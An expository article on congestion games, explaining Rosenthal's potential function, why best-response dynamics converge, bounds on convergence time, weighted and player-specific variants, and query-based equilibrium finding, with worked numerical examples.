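# Best-Response Dynamics and the Rosenthal Potential in Congestion Games, Compared with Query-Efficient Algorithms

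## Congestion games, pure equilibria and how the work is counted

Congestion games model the sharing of resources that get worse with use, such as roads, communication links or factory machines. Each player picks a set of resources and wants to minimize their total cost, where the cost of each resource depends only on how many players picked it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973) and proved that every one has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing their choice alone.

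An obvious way to look for a pure equilibrium is to let players switch one at a time, each to a better strategy, until nobody can improve. In a congestion game this process always stops, because every such switch lowers a single number, the Rosenthal potential. In some games, though, it takes exponentially many switches, which raises the practical question of when to use another method instead.

### The model

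A congestion game has $n$ players and a finite set $E$ of resources. Player $i$ has a set $S_i$ of strategies, and each strategy is itself a set of resources. A profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is one choice of strategy for every player. The load of a resource is the number of players using it:

$$n_e(s) = |\{i : e \in s_i\}|$$

Each resource $e$ has a cost function $f_e$, where $f_e(k)$ is what each user pays when $k$ players use it. The usual assumption is that $f_e$ never falls as $k$ rises. Player $i$ pays the sum over the resources chosen:

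$$c_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} f_e(n_e(s))$$

In *Congestion Games*, lecture slides for an Amsterdam course, Endriss (2024) points to two restrictions in these formulas. Costs add up across resources, with no synergies between them, and all users of a resource incur the same cost, regardless of individual tastes.

Now suppose player $i$ considers switching from $s_i$ to another strategy $t$ while everyone else (written $s_{-i}$) stays put. The load on resources that belong to both strategies does not change. On each newly joined resource the load goes up by one, because the player adds to the congestion there:

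$$c_i(t, s_{-i}) = \sum_{e \in t \cap s_i} f_e(n_e(s)) + \sum_{e \in t \setminus s_i} f_e(n_e(s) + 1)$$

The "+1" is easy to forget, and most of the calculations below depend on it. The switch is an improvement move if it strictly lowers the player's cost. A best response is a strategy $t$ that minimizes this cost, and best-response dynamics is a sequence of improvement moves in which the mover always takes a best response. A profile is a pure equilibrium if no player has an improvement move, that is, if $c_i(s) \le c_i(t, s_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every $t$ in $S_i$. "Pure" means that each player settles on one strategy, whereas players in a mixed equilibrium may choose at random.

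### Eight players on three links

Take eight players who all need to get from one point to another, with three parallel links between the points. Each player picks one link. The costs are $f_1(k) = k$, $f_2(k) = 2k$ and $f_3(k) = k + 3$:

| Load | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Link 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
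| Link 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The loads (4,2,2), meaning four players on link 1 and two on each of the others, form a pure equilibrium. Players on the same link face the same choices, so there are only six deviations to check:

| Player now on | Pays now | Would pay on link 1 | Would pay on link 2 | Would pay on link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | 4 | – | $f_2(3) = 6$ | $f_3(3) = 6$ |
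| Link 2 | 4 | $f_1(5) = 5$ | – | $f_3(3) = 6$ |
| Link 3 | 5 | $f_1(5) = 5$ | $f_2(3) = 6$ | – |

No deviation lowers anyone's cost. The closest call is a player on link 3, who would pay 5 on link 1 and already pays 5. A tie is not an improvement move, so the profile stands. (If that player switched anyway, the loads would become (5,2,1), which is also an equilibrium, so equilibria need not be unique.)

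The loads (8,0,0) are not an equilibrium. Each player has cost 8, but a player who switched would have cost $f_2(1) = 2$ on link 2 or $f_3(1) = 4$ on link 3. Both switches are improvement moves, but only the one to link 2 is a best response. Best-response dynamics reaches an equilibrium in three moves. The first gives (7,1,0). The next player to move can choose link 2 or link 3, since both give cost 4, and either choice leads to (5,2,1) after the third move.

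An equilibrium also need not minimize the players' total cost. For the eight players, the total is 34 at (4,2,2), the lowest possible, but 37 at (5,2,1). The gap is larger in one of Endriss's examples, where ten travellers choose between a route that always takes 10 minutes and a route that takes as many minutes as it has users. All ten taking the second route is an equilibrium with 100 minutes of travel in total, whereas an even split would total 75.

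### What Rosenthal set out to show

Traffic models of the time mostly treated traffic as a fluid that could divide in any proportion. In a companion paper, *The network equilibrium problem in integers*, Rosenthal (1973) argued that this fails when each decision-maker controls one indivisible unit, as a driver does. Rounding a fluid solution to whole travellers can badly distort the flows. In one of the paper's examples, six travellers start at the same node and go to six different destinations. Each has a private direct route, which costs 40 times the square of its flow, and an indirect route through a shared road, which costs 7 plus that road's flow. In the fluid model, each traveller sends half a unit along each route, because the costs are then equal, at $40 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 10$ for the direct route and $7 + 3 = 10$ for the shared road. A whole traveller faces a cost of 40 on the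 direct route and at most 13 on the shared road, so at the only equilibrium all six take the shared road, and it carries 6 units of flow instead of the 3 that the fluid model predicts.

When travellers are indivisible, the problem becomes a game with finitely many strategy profiles, and the existence of a pure equilibrium no longer follows automatically. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but some finite games have no pure equilibrium.

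Matching pennies is the standard example of a game with no pure equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If both show heads, the second player gains by switching to tails. The first then gains by switching to tails, the second by switching back to heads, and the first by switching back too, which returns them to the start. These moves pass through all four profiles, so some player can always gain by switching, and improvement moves cycle forever.

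Play can cycle even in a game that has a pure equilibrium. Endriss gives a three-by-three game with matching pennies in one corner and, in the opposite corner, a pure equilibrium where both players get 5. A player who leaves the matching-pennies corner while the other stays gets −5, so play that starts there cycles and never reaches the equilibrium. Rosenthal's result is therefore stronger than an existence claim, because it shows both that congestion games have pure equilibria and that improvement moves in them cannot cycle.

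The guarantee does depend on each player controlling a single unit. Rosenthal showed this with a taxi dispatcher. Player 1 sends one vehicle and player 2 sends two, every vehicle starts by going left or right, and each player wants to minimise the sum of their own vehicles' costs. The entries are the costs to player 1 and player 2:

| | Player 2: both left | Player 2: one each way | Player 2: both right |
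|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: left | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
| Player 1: right | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

If player 1 goes left, player 2 does best by sending one vehicle each way. Player 1 then prefers right (6 against 7), player 2 responds by sending both vehicles right (14 against 15), player 1 goes back to left (5 against 7), and player 2 returns to one each way. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

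### Special cases

How hard a congestion game is depends a great deal on which sets of resources the players may choose. Four special cases matter most.

A game is symmetric if all players have the same set of strategies. The lecture slides *Games with pure equilibria* (Serna, 2026) describe a factory with two production lines, each with a cutting machine and a packing machine, and three orders that can each go to either line. An order on the first line takes 3, 5 or 11 hours in total when one, two or three orders share the line; on the second line it takes 4, 7 or 18. Two orders on the first line and one on the second is an equilibrium, with times of 5, 5 and 4 hours.

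In a network congestion game the resources are edges of a network and a strategy is a path from the player's origin to the player's destination. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give a small one with three players, A, B and C, who all travel from $S$ to $T$. The edge costs at loads 1, 2 and 3 are:

- $S \to X$: 2, 3, 5
- $S \to Y$: 4, 6, 7
- $X \to Y$: 1, 2, 8
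- $X \to T$: 2, 3, 6
- $Y \to T$: 1, 5, 6

If A takes $SXYT$, B takes $SXT$ and C takes $SYT$, their costs are 9, 5 and 9. C can lower its cost to 8 by switching to $SXT$. C then no longer uses $Y \to T$, so A's cost falls to 7, and A can lower it to 5 by switching to $SYT$. The costs are now 5, 6 and 6, and no player can improve by switching. The game is also symmetric because all three players share an origin and a destination, which would not hold if their endpoints differed.

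Parallel links are the simplest network, with one origin, one destination and $m$ edges between them. The eight-player game above uses such a network. Each of its strategies is a single resource, so it is a singleton game.

In a matroid congestion game, each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. The bases all have the same size, and any resource that is in one basis but not another can be replaced by some resource from the other to give a valid strategy. Spanning trees, which connect a set of points without any loop, are the usual example. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, a talk by Röglin (2006) on joint work with Heiner Ackermann and Berthold Vöcking, gives an example with two players. Each player has a triangle and must connect its three corners by choosing two of its edges. The triangles share an edge that costs 1 if one player uses it and 5 per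 player if both do. Player 1's private edges cost 1 and 6, and player 2's cost 3 and 4.

Both players start on their private edges, each with a cost of 7. Player 2 swaps the edge of cost 4 for the shared edge, which lowers player 2's cost to 4. Player 1 then swaps the edge of cost 6 for the shared edge, which lowers player 1's cost to 6 and raises player 2's to 8. Player 2 returns to the private edges at a cost of 7, and player 1's cost falls to 2. Every move replaces one edge with one other edge, and this property makes matroid games well behaved. Paths lack it because a detour may replace one edge with several.

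### Three ways to count the work

Röglin's talk distinguishes how many best responses players need to reach an equilibrium from how hard it is to compute one. A third measure of work applies when nobody knows the costs in advance.

The number of **improvement moves** is the length of play when players switch one at a time with no central coordinator. In the example, best-response dynamics takes 3 moves from (8,0,0). The count excludes the work of finding each move, and it can depend on the starting profile and the order in which players move.

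**Computing time with known costs.** Here an algorithm receives the whole description of the game and need not imitate the players. It counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description. That description is short compared with the game. Eight players on three links have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ profiles, but the 24 numbers in the cost table determine the whole game. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that the question is interesting only because the description is short, since an algorithm given the full payoff table could search it. They proved that symmetric network games have a polynomial algorithm, while for network games in general finding a pure equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems that ask for a local optimum when each single improvement step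 is easy to compute. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding any Nash equilibrium of a network congestion game, with mixed ones allowed, is complete for a related class called CLS, even when each edge's cost is a constant times its load. This is strong evidence that no polynomial algorithm exists.

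**Payoff queries with unknown costs.** In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013) observe that nobody is likely to know the full payoff function of a large game, but it may be possible to try out a strategy profile, for example in a simulator, and see every player's payoff. Each such trial is a payoff query, and an algorithm is measured by the number of queries it needs to identify an equilibrium. Computation between queries is unlimited and not counted.

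In the example, a query at loads (4,2,2) returns the costs 4, 4 and 5. A second query at (5,3,0) returns $f_1(5) = 5$ and $f_2(3) = 6$. Costs never fall with load, so $f_3(3)$ is at least 5. Every possible deviation therefore costs at least 5, and no player's current cost is higher than that. Two queries, revealing 5 of the 24 numbers, are enough to confirm the equilibrium, but an algorithm would first have to find (4,2,2). Best-response dynamics can take many queries, because a player has to learn what the alternatives cost before moving. Fearnley and colleagues note that a query algorithm can simulate each step with at most $nk$ queries, where $k$ is the number of strategies per player, and ask how much better an algorithm could do if it did not have to follow the players' moves.

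A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In symmetric network games, for instance, an algorithm can compute an equilibrium from known costs in polynomial time, while best-response dynamics can take exponentially many moves.

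## The Rosenthal potential and why improvement moves must stop

Rosenthal's proof that improvement moves must stop attaches a single number to each profile. For every resource, add up its costs at loads 1, 2 and so on up to the current load, then add these sums over all the resources:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{e \in E} \sum_{k=1}^{n_e(s)} f_e(k)$$

This is the Rosenthal potential. At loads (4,2,2) in the eight-player game, link 1 contributes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, link 2 contributes 2 + 4 = 6 and link 3 contributes 4 + 5 = 9, so the potential is 25.

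### What one move does to the potential

Suppose player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $t$ while everyone else stays put.

- A resource in both $s_i$ and $t$ keeps its load, so its contribution to $\Phi$ stays the same.
- A resource that the player leaves drops from load $n_e(s)$ to $n_e(s) - 1$. Its sum loses the last term, $f_e(n_e(s))$, which is what the player was paying there.
- A resource that the player joins rises from load $n_e(s)$ to $n_e(s) + 1$. Its sum gains the term $f_e(n_e(s) + 1)$, which is what the player now pays there.

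Adding these up gives

$$\Phi(t, s_{-i}) - \Phi(s) = \sum_{e \in t \setminus s_i} f_e(n_e(s)+1) - \sum_{e \in s_i \setminus t} f_e(n_e(s))$$

The right-hand side is also the change in the player's own cost, because the resources common to $s_i$ and $t$ cost the player the same before and after and cancel out. So

$$\Phi(t, s_{-i}) - \Phi(s) = c_i(t, s_{-i}) - c_i(s)$$

Fabrikant and colleagues give a shorter proof, which also makes it easier to see later why the result fails in other games. The players join their resources one at a time, in any order, and each is charged the cost at the load on arrival. If four players use a link, their charges are $f(1)$, $f(2)$, $f(3)$ and $f(4)$ whoever comes first, so the charges always add up to $\Phi$. Because the order doesn't matter, the player who is about to switch can go last. The switch then leaves everyone else's charge unchanged, and the last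 player is charged the true cost because everyone else has already joined. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as that player's cost does.

Neither proof assumes that costs rise with load. The identity also holds when users split a fixed fee, so that each pays less as more players join.

### Why play stops

An improvement move lowers the mover's cost, so it lowers $\Phi$ by the same amount. Since $\Phi$ falls at every move, play can never return to an earlier profile. There are finitely many profiles, so play must stop. It can only stop at a profile where nobody has an improvement move, which is a pure equilibrium. Play can start from any profile, so this also proves that an equilibrium exists.

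Here are the best responses from (8,0,0) in the eight-player game:

| Loads | Mover's cost | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,0,0) | – | 36 | 64 |
| (7,1,0) | 8 → 2 | 30 | 51 |
| (6,2,0) | 7 → 4 | 27 | 44 |
| (5,2,1) | 6 → 4 | 25 | 37 |

The potential falls by 6, 3 and 2, matching the reductions in the three movers' costs. If the first mover had chosen link 3 instead, its cost would have been 4 rather than 2, and the potential would have fallen only to 32. That is still an improvement move, so the proof covers it too.

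The other equilibrium, (4,2,2), also has potential 25, because the switch that turns it into (5,2,1) leaves the mover's cost unchanged. If players switched when indifferent, they could go back and forth between these two profiles forever, so an improvement move must strictly lower the mover's cost.

The proof says very little about how soon play stops. On its own it only rules out more moves than there are profiles.

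### What the potential is not

The potential is not the players' total cost, and Fabrikant and colleagues warn against reading it as any measure of social welfare. In the table above both numbers fall together, but they can also move in opposite directions. Take Endriss's ten travellers again. Start with five on the route that always takes 10 minutes and five on the one that takes a minute per user, and let travellers switch to the second route one at a time:

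| Users of the second route | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 65 | 61 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 55 |
| Total minutes | 75 | 76 | 79 | 84 | 91 | 100 |

The first traveller to switch saves 4 minutes, and the five people already on the route lose a minute each. The potential records only the 4 minutes saved. (The last switch is a tie, so play would stop at nine users.)

An equilibrium also need not minimize the potential. A profile with the lowest potential is always an equilibrium, because no move can lower the potential. But play stops at any profile where no single player can lower the potential, and another profile may have a lower one. Rosenthal gave a two-player game with one equilibrium that costs the players 1 and 2 and another that costs them 1 each. A game with these costs can be built from three resources. Resource $a$ costs 1 for one user and 3 each for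 two, $b$ costs 1, and $c$ costs 2. Player 1 chooses $a$ or $b$, and player 2 chooses $a$ or $c$.

- If player 1 takes $b$ and player 2 takes $a$, both pay 1 and the potential is 2.
- If player 1 takes $a$ and player 2 takes $c$, they pay 1 and 2 and the potential is 3. Player 2 would pay 3 on $a$, and player 1 would still pay 1 on $b$, so neither can improve.

Both players must change strategies to get from the second equilibrium to the first. Following the players' moves therefore may not lead to the lowest potential, though on some networks a flow algorithm can find it.

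### Which games have a potential

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned Rosenthal's argument into a general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). They call a function on profiles an exact potential if, whenever one player changes strategy, the function changes by exactly the change in that player's payoff. They also named the property that Rosenthal's proof establishes, the finite improvement property, which a game has if every sequence of improvement moves is finite. Every finite game with an exact potential has this property, by the argument above.

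Their more surprising result is a converse. Any finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game, meaning that one can relabel its strategies as sets of resources so that every player's cost comes out the same in every profile. To see why, let $P$ be the potential. The difference $c_i(s) - P(s)$ does not change when player $i$ changes strategy, so it depends only on what the others do, and we can write $c_i(s) = P(s) + D_i(s_{-i})$. Two sets of resources then reproduce the two parts:

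- For each profile $s$, create a resource that player $i$ uses whenever player $i$ plays $s_i$. All $n$ players use it only if the profile is exactly $s$. Let it cost $P(s)$ at load $n$ and nothing at lower loads.
- For each player $i$ and each combination $y$ of the other players' strategies, create a resource that player $i$ always uses. Any other player uses it too, unless that player is playing their own part of $y$. Player $i$ is then alone on it exactly when the others play $y$. Let it cost $D_i(y)$ at load 1 and nothing at higher loads.

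The result is a congestion game only in a formal sense. It needs more resources than the original game has profiles, and its costs may be negative and need not rise with load.

An exact potential is also easy to rule out. Suppose two players alternate moves, each switching strategy and then switching back. These four moves return the game to where it started, so the net change in any exact potential is zero, and the movers' gains and losses must sum to zero. In matching pennies, each of the four moves gains the mover two pennies, for a sum of 8, so no exact potential exists.

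Termination does not require an exact potential, though, only a number that falls with every improvement move, by whatever amount. Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate this with the party affiliation game. Each of $n$ players joins one of two parties, written as $s_i = 1$ or $s_i = -1$. Each pair of players has a weight $w_{ij}$, positive for friends and negative for enemies. Player $i$'s payoff is the sign of $\sum_j s_i s_j w_{ij}$, so it is 1 if the player's weights with members of their own party add up to more than their weights with members of the other party, and −1 if they add up to less. The sum of $s_i s_j w_{ij}$ over all pairs rises whenever a player gains by switching, so its negative falls.

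Suppose A and B are friends with weight 3, A and C are friends with weight 2, and B and C are enemies with weight −1. If B is in one party and the other two are in the other, the sum is −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, and A and B both have payoff −1. The sum rises to 4 if B switches and to 2 if A switches instead, but the mover's payoff goes up by 2 in both cases. The sum always moves in the same direction as the mover's payoff, but not always by the same amount. No other function would match every payoff change exactly either. If all three start in the same party, and then A leaves, C leaves, A returns and C returns, the movers' payoffs change by −2, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 4 rather than zero. By Monderer and Shapley's result, this is not a congestion game, although improvement moves in it always stop.

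An ordinal potential only has to change in the right direction when a player moves. Monderer and Shapley's "generalized ordinal potential" is looser still, since it only has to improve whenever a player does. Every finite game with the finite improvement property has a generalized ordinal potential. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) gives a simple one, the number of profiles from which improvement moves can lead to the present one. Each improvement move adds at least one profile to the count. This doesn't help find an equilibrium, because computing the count requires knowing all the sequences of moves. The class of games with such a potential is wide, as Fabrikant and colleagues showed that any problem in PLS can be recast as a game in which a potential of this kind guarantees pure equilibria.

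### When players move at the same time

Rosenthal's identity applies when one player moves and the others stay put, since only one player can be last in the line. Suppose two players share one of two identical links, each with cost $f(k) = k$. Both pay 2, and either would pay 1 on the empty link. If both switch at once, they meet on the other link and pay 2 again, and they can keep switching forever. The potential is 3 when they share a link and 2 when they don't. The first player's move alone would lower it from 3 to 2, but the second player's move then raises it back to 3.

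The same thing happens to the eight players on three links. From (8,0,0), everyone's best response is link 2, which would cost 2 if only one player moved there. If all eight move there at once, each has a cost of 16 and the potential rises from 36 to 72. Link 1 is now empty and would cost a single player 1, so all eight move back.

Play can fail to settle even when costs fall with load. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) studies travellers who benefit from sharing a road, and gives an example in which two travellers each try to join the other, so they keep swapping places and never meet. Play does settle in that model if travellers ignore the effect of their own move on the load. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes a game that always converges when players move one at a time, but gives an example in which five players who all respond at once cycle.

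Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, drew the potential of every profile at random and let all players best-respond at once. With two players and enough strategies, play almost always ends up alternating between two profiles, $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$. It reaches this cycle within about 16 rounds with probability 99%, however many strategies there are. The profiles $(a, b')$ and $(a', b)$ are both equilibria, so, as in the example with two links, the players would reach an equilibrium if only one of them moved.

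When two players best-respond simultaneously, they can't enter a cycle longer than two rounds. Player 1's choice in each round responds to player 2's choice in the previous round, which responded to player 1's choice in the round before that. Simultaneous play therefore consists of two interleaved sequences of alternating best responses, and each sequence must stop because of the potential. If both stop at the same equilibrium, play settles there. Otherwise, it alternates between two strategy profiles.

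With three or more players this decomposition fails, but Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found in simulations that play usually reaches an equilibrium, with a probability that approaches one as the number of strategies grows. I would not apply this to congestion games without checking. In a random game, different players' best responses are largely unrelated, whereas on parallel links everyone sees the same low-delay link and moves to it together, as the eight players do.

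### When players have different weights

In a weighted congestion game, player $i$ has a weight $w_i$, such as the size of a shipment, and a resource's cost depends on the total weight of its users. Players still move one at a time, but the argument that puts them in a line no longer works. The sum of the charges now depends on the players' order, so moving a player to the end of the line can change it. For example, a resource might have cost $x^2$ at total weight $x$ and two users with weights 1 and 2. Each user is charged the cost on arrival times their weight. (Multiplying a player's costs by a constant does not affect which moves are improvements.) If the lighter player comes first, the charges sum to $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 9 = 19$. If the heavier player comes first, they sum to $2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 9 = 17$.

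With cost $x$ instead of $x^2$, the charges are $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 = 7$ in one order and $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3 = 7$ in the other. The order never matters when costs are affine (of the form $ax + b$), so weighted games with affine costs do have an exact potential. According to Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, only affine costs guarantee one.

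For the exponential cost $e^x$, we get a potential by multiplying player $i$'s costs by $1 - e^{-w_i}$ instead. A player whose arrival brings the total weight to $W$ is then charged $e^W - e^{W - w_i}$. When we add up these charges, everything cancels except the first and last terms, whatever order the players arrive in. Each player's multiplier has to be the same on every resource, so all the resources need the same exponent.

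Outside these two families there may be no equilibrium at all. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2022), in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, construct a family of such games, and the smallest have just two players. Here is one of them, rescaled to whole numbers. Resources $a_0$ and $b_0$ cost $9x$, and resources $a_1$ and $b_1$ cost $2x^2$. The heavy player has weight 2 and chooses $\{a_0, a_1\}$ or $\{b_0, b_1\}$. The light player has weight 1 and chooses $\{a_0, b_1\}$ or $\{b_0, a_1\}$. The entries are the costs to the heavy and the light player:

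| | Light: $a_0, b_1$ | Light: $b_0, a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy: $a_0, a_1$ | 35, 29 | 36, 27 |
| Heavy: $b_0, b_1$ | 36, 27 | 35, 29 |

The two players always share exactly one resource. The heavy player prefers to share one with cost $9x$ (35 against 36), and the light player prefers to share one with cost $2x^2$ (27 against 29). Whichever they share, one of them can gain by switching, so the game is matching pennies again.

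Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, determined exactly which sets of continuous cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium in every weighted game built from them. With three or more players, the functions must all be affine, or all have the form $ae^{\varphi x} + b$ with the same $\varphi$. With two players, every function must be monotonic and any two non-constant ones must be affine transformations of each other, which $9x$ and $2x^2$ are not. The condition for three or more players excludes some costs used in practice. Traffic engineers often use fourth powers of the flow, and queueing models of telecommunication links use delays of the form $1/(u - x)$, where $u$ is the link's capacity. Harks and Klimm show that both kinds of cost allow three-player games without a pure equilibrium.

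Dunkel and Schulz, in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games*, proved that deciding whether a weighted network game has a pure Nash equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, even for a fixed number of players who each send their whole weight along one path. However, if costs are polynomials of degree $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, there is always a profile in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of $d$. Christodoulou and colleagues showed that no constant factor works for all $d$, because for large $d$ some games have no profile that is stable to within a factor of $\sqrt{d}/(2 \ln d)$.

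On parallel links, improvement moves must stop even when players have weights, provided costs never fall with load. Milchtaich shows this without using a potential. Suppose improvement moves formed a cycle. Among the links whose load changes during the cycle, find the highest cost that ever occurs. That link has this cost at its greatest load, so some player must join the link and bring it to that load. The player joined to save money, so the link they left cost even more before the move. Its load also changes during the cycle, which contradicts the choice of the highest cost.

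The problem with weights also depends on players being indivisible and large enough to affect congestion individually. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) considers infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect on the total. If each player's contribution to congestion is a single positive number, rescaling the players' costs always gives a potential, even when some players are heavier than others. The potential can fail to exist once players contribute to several kinds of congestion in different proportions.

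### When players have different costs

Now suppose the players again have equal weights but different cost functions, so that player $i$ has cost $f_{i,e}(k)$ on resource $e$. For example, two drivers on the same road may value their time differently. In Milchtaich's ecological examples, animals choose between feeding patches and differ in their food preferences or in how much they fear predators. The sum that defines $\Phi$ no longer makes sense because there is no single $f_e$ for each resource.

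Milchtaich proved that if each player picks one resource, and no player's cost ever falls with load, a pure equilibrium still exists. But best responses can cycle. In his example there are three players and three links, and each player has a favourite link, a second choice and a link they never want:

| | Favourite | Second choice | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Link 3 | Link 2 | Link 1 |
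| Player 2 | Link 1 | Link 3 | Link 2 |
| Player 3 | Link 2 | Link 1 | Link 3 |

Only the order of each player's costs matters, so let the favourite cost 1 alone and 4 shared, and the second choice 2 alone and 3 shared. Start with player 1 on link 2 and the other two on link 1, written (2,1,1). The following moves are all best responses:

| Move | New profile | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 to link 3 | (3,1,1) | 2 → 1 |
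| Player 2 to link 3 | (3,3,1) | 4 → 3 |
| Player 3 to link 2 | (3,3,2) | 2 → 1 |
| Player 1 to link 2 | (2,3,2) | 4 → 3 |
| Player 2 to link 1 | (2,1,2) | 2 → 1 |
| Player 3 to link 1 | (2,1,1) | 4 → 3 |

The players are back where they started, so the game has no potential, not even an ordinal one. It still has two equilibria, (3,1,2), where each player is alone on their favourite link, and (2,3,1), where each is alone on their second choice. At each of the six profiles in the cycle, a second player could also improve, and if that player moves first, play reaches an equilibrium immediately. If a coin toss decides which of the two moves first, play lasts two moves on average.

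Milchtaich showed that from any profile of a game with $n$ players and $r$ links, some sequence of at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ best responses leads to an equilibrium. A game is called weakly acyclic if every profile has such a sequence, of any finite length. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) represents a game as a graph whose points are profiles and whose arrows are best responses. The graph of a potential game has no cycles, while the graph of a weakly acyclic game may have cycles but always has a path out of them to an equilibrium. If the next mover is chosen at random, play in a weakly acyclic game eventually reaches an equilibrium with probability one.

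Play might take a long time to stop. In *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, Ackermann and Röglin (2018) studied games in which each player chooses between only two resources. They drew each resource as a point and each player as a line joining that player's two resources. If the drawing is a tree, best responses cannot cycle. If it is a ring, they can, but random play still ends after a number of moves that grows at most quadratically with the number of players. For single-resource games in general, they conjecture from simulations, without a proof, that the expected time can grow faster than any polynomial.

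Milchtaich's results for games in which each player picks one link, with costs that may differ between players except in the first row, are as follows:

| | Equal weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same costs for all players | Improvement moves always stop | Improvement moves always stop |
| Two links | Improvement moves always stop | Improvement moves always stop |
| Two players | Best responses always stop | Best responses always stop |
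| General case | Some sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium | There may be no equilibrium |

With two players, improvement moves can cycle where best responses don't, as in Milchtaich's example on three links. The bottom right entry needs only three players and three links. In Milchtaich's example for it, the weights are 1, 2 and 3, and each player has two links worth considering, called left and right here. Player 2 always wants the opposite side from player 1, player 3 the opposite from player 2, and player 1 the opposite from player 3. These preferences cannot all be satisfied at once.

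Matroid games with player-specific costs always have a pure equilibrium, as single-link games do. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) states that a polynomial number of improvement moves is always enough to reach an equilibrium in these matroid games, if the right players move. Milchtaich later found that some network games with player-specific costs have no pure equilibrium, and Ackermann and Skopalik proved that deciding whether such a game has one is NP-complete.

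## Games in which improvement moves stop quickly

The potential limits the number of moves as soon as the size of the costs is known. Suppose a game has $m$ resources and every cost is a whole number from 0 to $D$. The potential adds up at most $n$ costs for each resource, so it never exceeds $nmD$. It can't fall below zero either, and every improvement move lowers it by at least 1, because the mover saves a whole number. Play therefore stops after at most

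$$n \cdot m \cdot D$$

moves, whoever moves and whichever improvement they pick.

For the eight players on three links, the highest cost is 16, so the bound is $8 \cdot 3 \cdot 16 = 384$ moves. The potential of the starting profile often gives a much smaller bound. At (8,0,0) the potential is 36, and no profile has a potential below 25, so at most 11 improvement moves can follow, and best responses took 3.

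The bound is useful when costs are small. If each resource's cost equals its load, then $D = n$ and play stops within $n^2 m$ moves. The bound is nearly useless when costs are large, because it isn't polynomial in the length of the game's description. Adding one digit to each entry of the cost table multiplies $D$ by ten. With 100 players, 10 links and costs of up to $10^{20}$, the table has 1,000 entries of about 20 digits each and fits in a small file, but the bound is $10^{23}$ moves.

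Large costs don't necessarily make play long. Multiplying every cost by a million leaves the players' moves unchanged but makes the bound a million times larger.

### Ranks instead of costs

Ieong, McGrew and colleagues (2005), in *Fast and Compact*, removed $D$ from the bound for games in which each player picks a single resource. A player on resource $e$ gains by moving to $e'$ exactly when

$$f_{e'}(n_{e'} + 1) < f_e(n_e)$$

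Whether a move is an improvement depends only on which of two entries in the cost table is larger. If we replace each of the $nm$ entries by its rank in sorted order, giving equal entries the same rank, every comparison comes out as before, so the improvement moves and the resulting play do not change.

The game with ranks as costs is also a congestion game, so it has a Rosenthal potential. This potential is a sum of $n$ terms, one per player, and each term is at most $nm$, the highest possible rank. The potential is therefore at most $n^2 m$, and it falls by at least 1 at every improvement move. Play stops after at most $n^2 m$ moves, which for the 100 players on 10 links is 100,000 instead of $10^{23}$.

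In the eight-player game, the 24 entries take only 14 different values, so their ranks run from 1 to 14. The ranks would stay the same if every cost $c$ became $10^c$.

The proof doesn't assume that costs rise with load. Ieong and colleagues were thinking of factories choosing among suppliers, whose prices may fall with the first few orders and then rise. The proof also covers any improvement move, so players who take the first better option they notice still reach an equilibrium quickly. But the players must share one cost table. If each has their own costs, no single ranking describes everybody's preferences, and best responses can cycle, as in Milchtaich's example.

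Ieong and colleagues constructed games with a sequence of improvement moves whose length is proportional to $n^{3/2} m$, compared with the upper bound of $n^2 m$. Their lower bound for best responses is smaller, proportional to $\min(nm, n^2)$, but it holds for every best-response sequence from the given start in their example. They conjectured that best-response sequences never take more than a constant times $nm$ moves. The potential alone is not enough to prove this, because it falls at every improvement move, whether or not the move is a best response.

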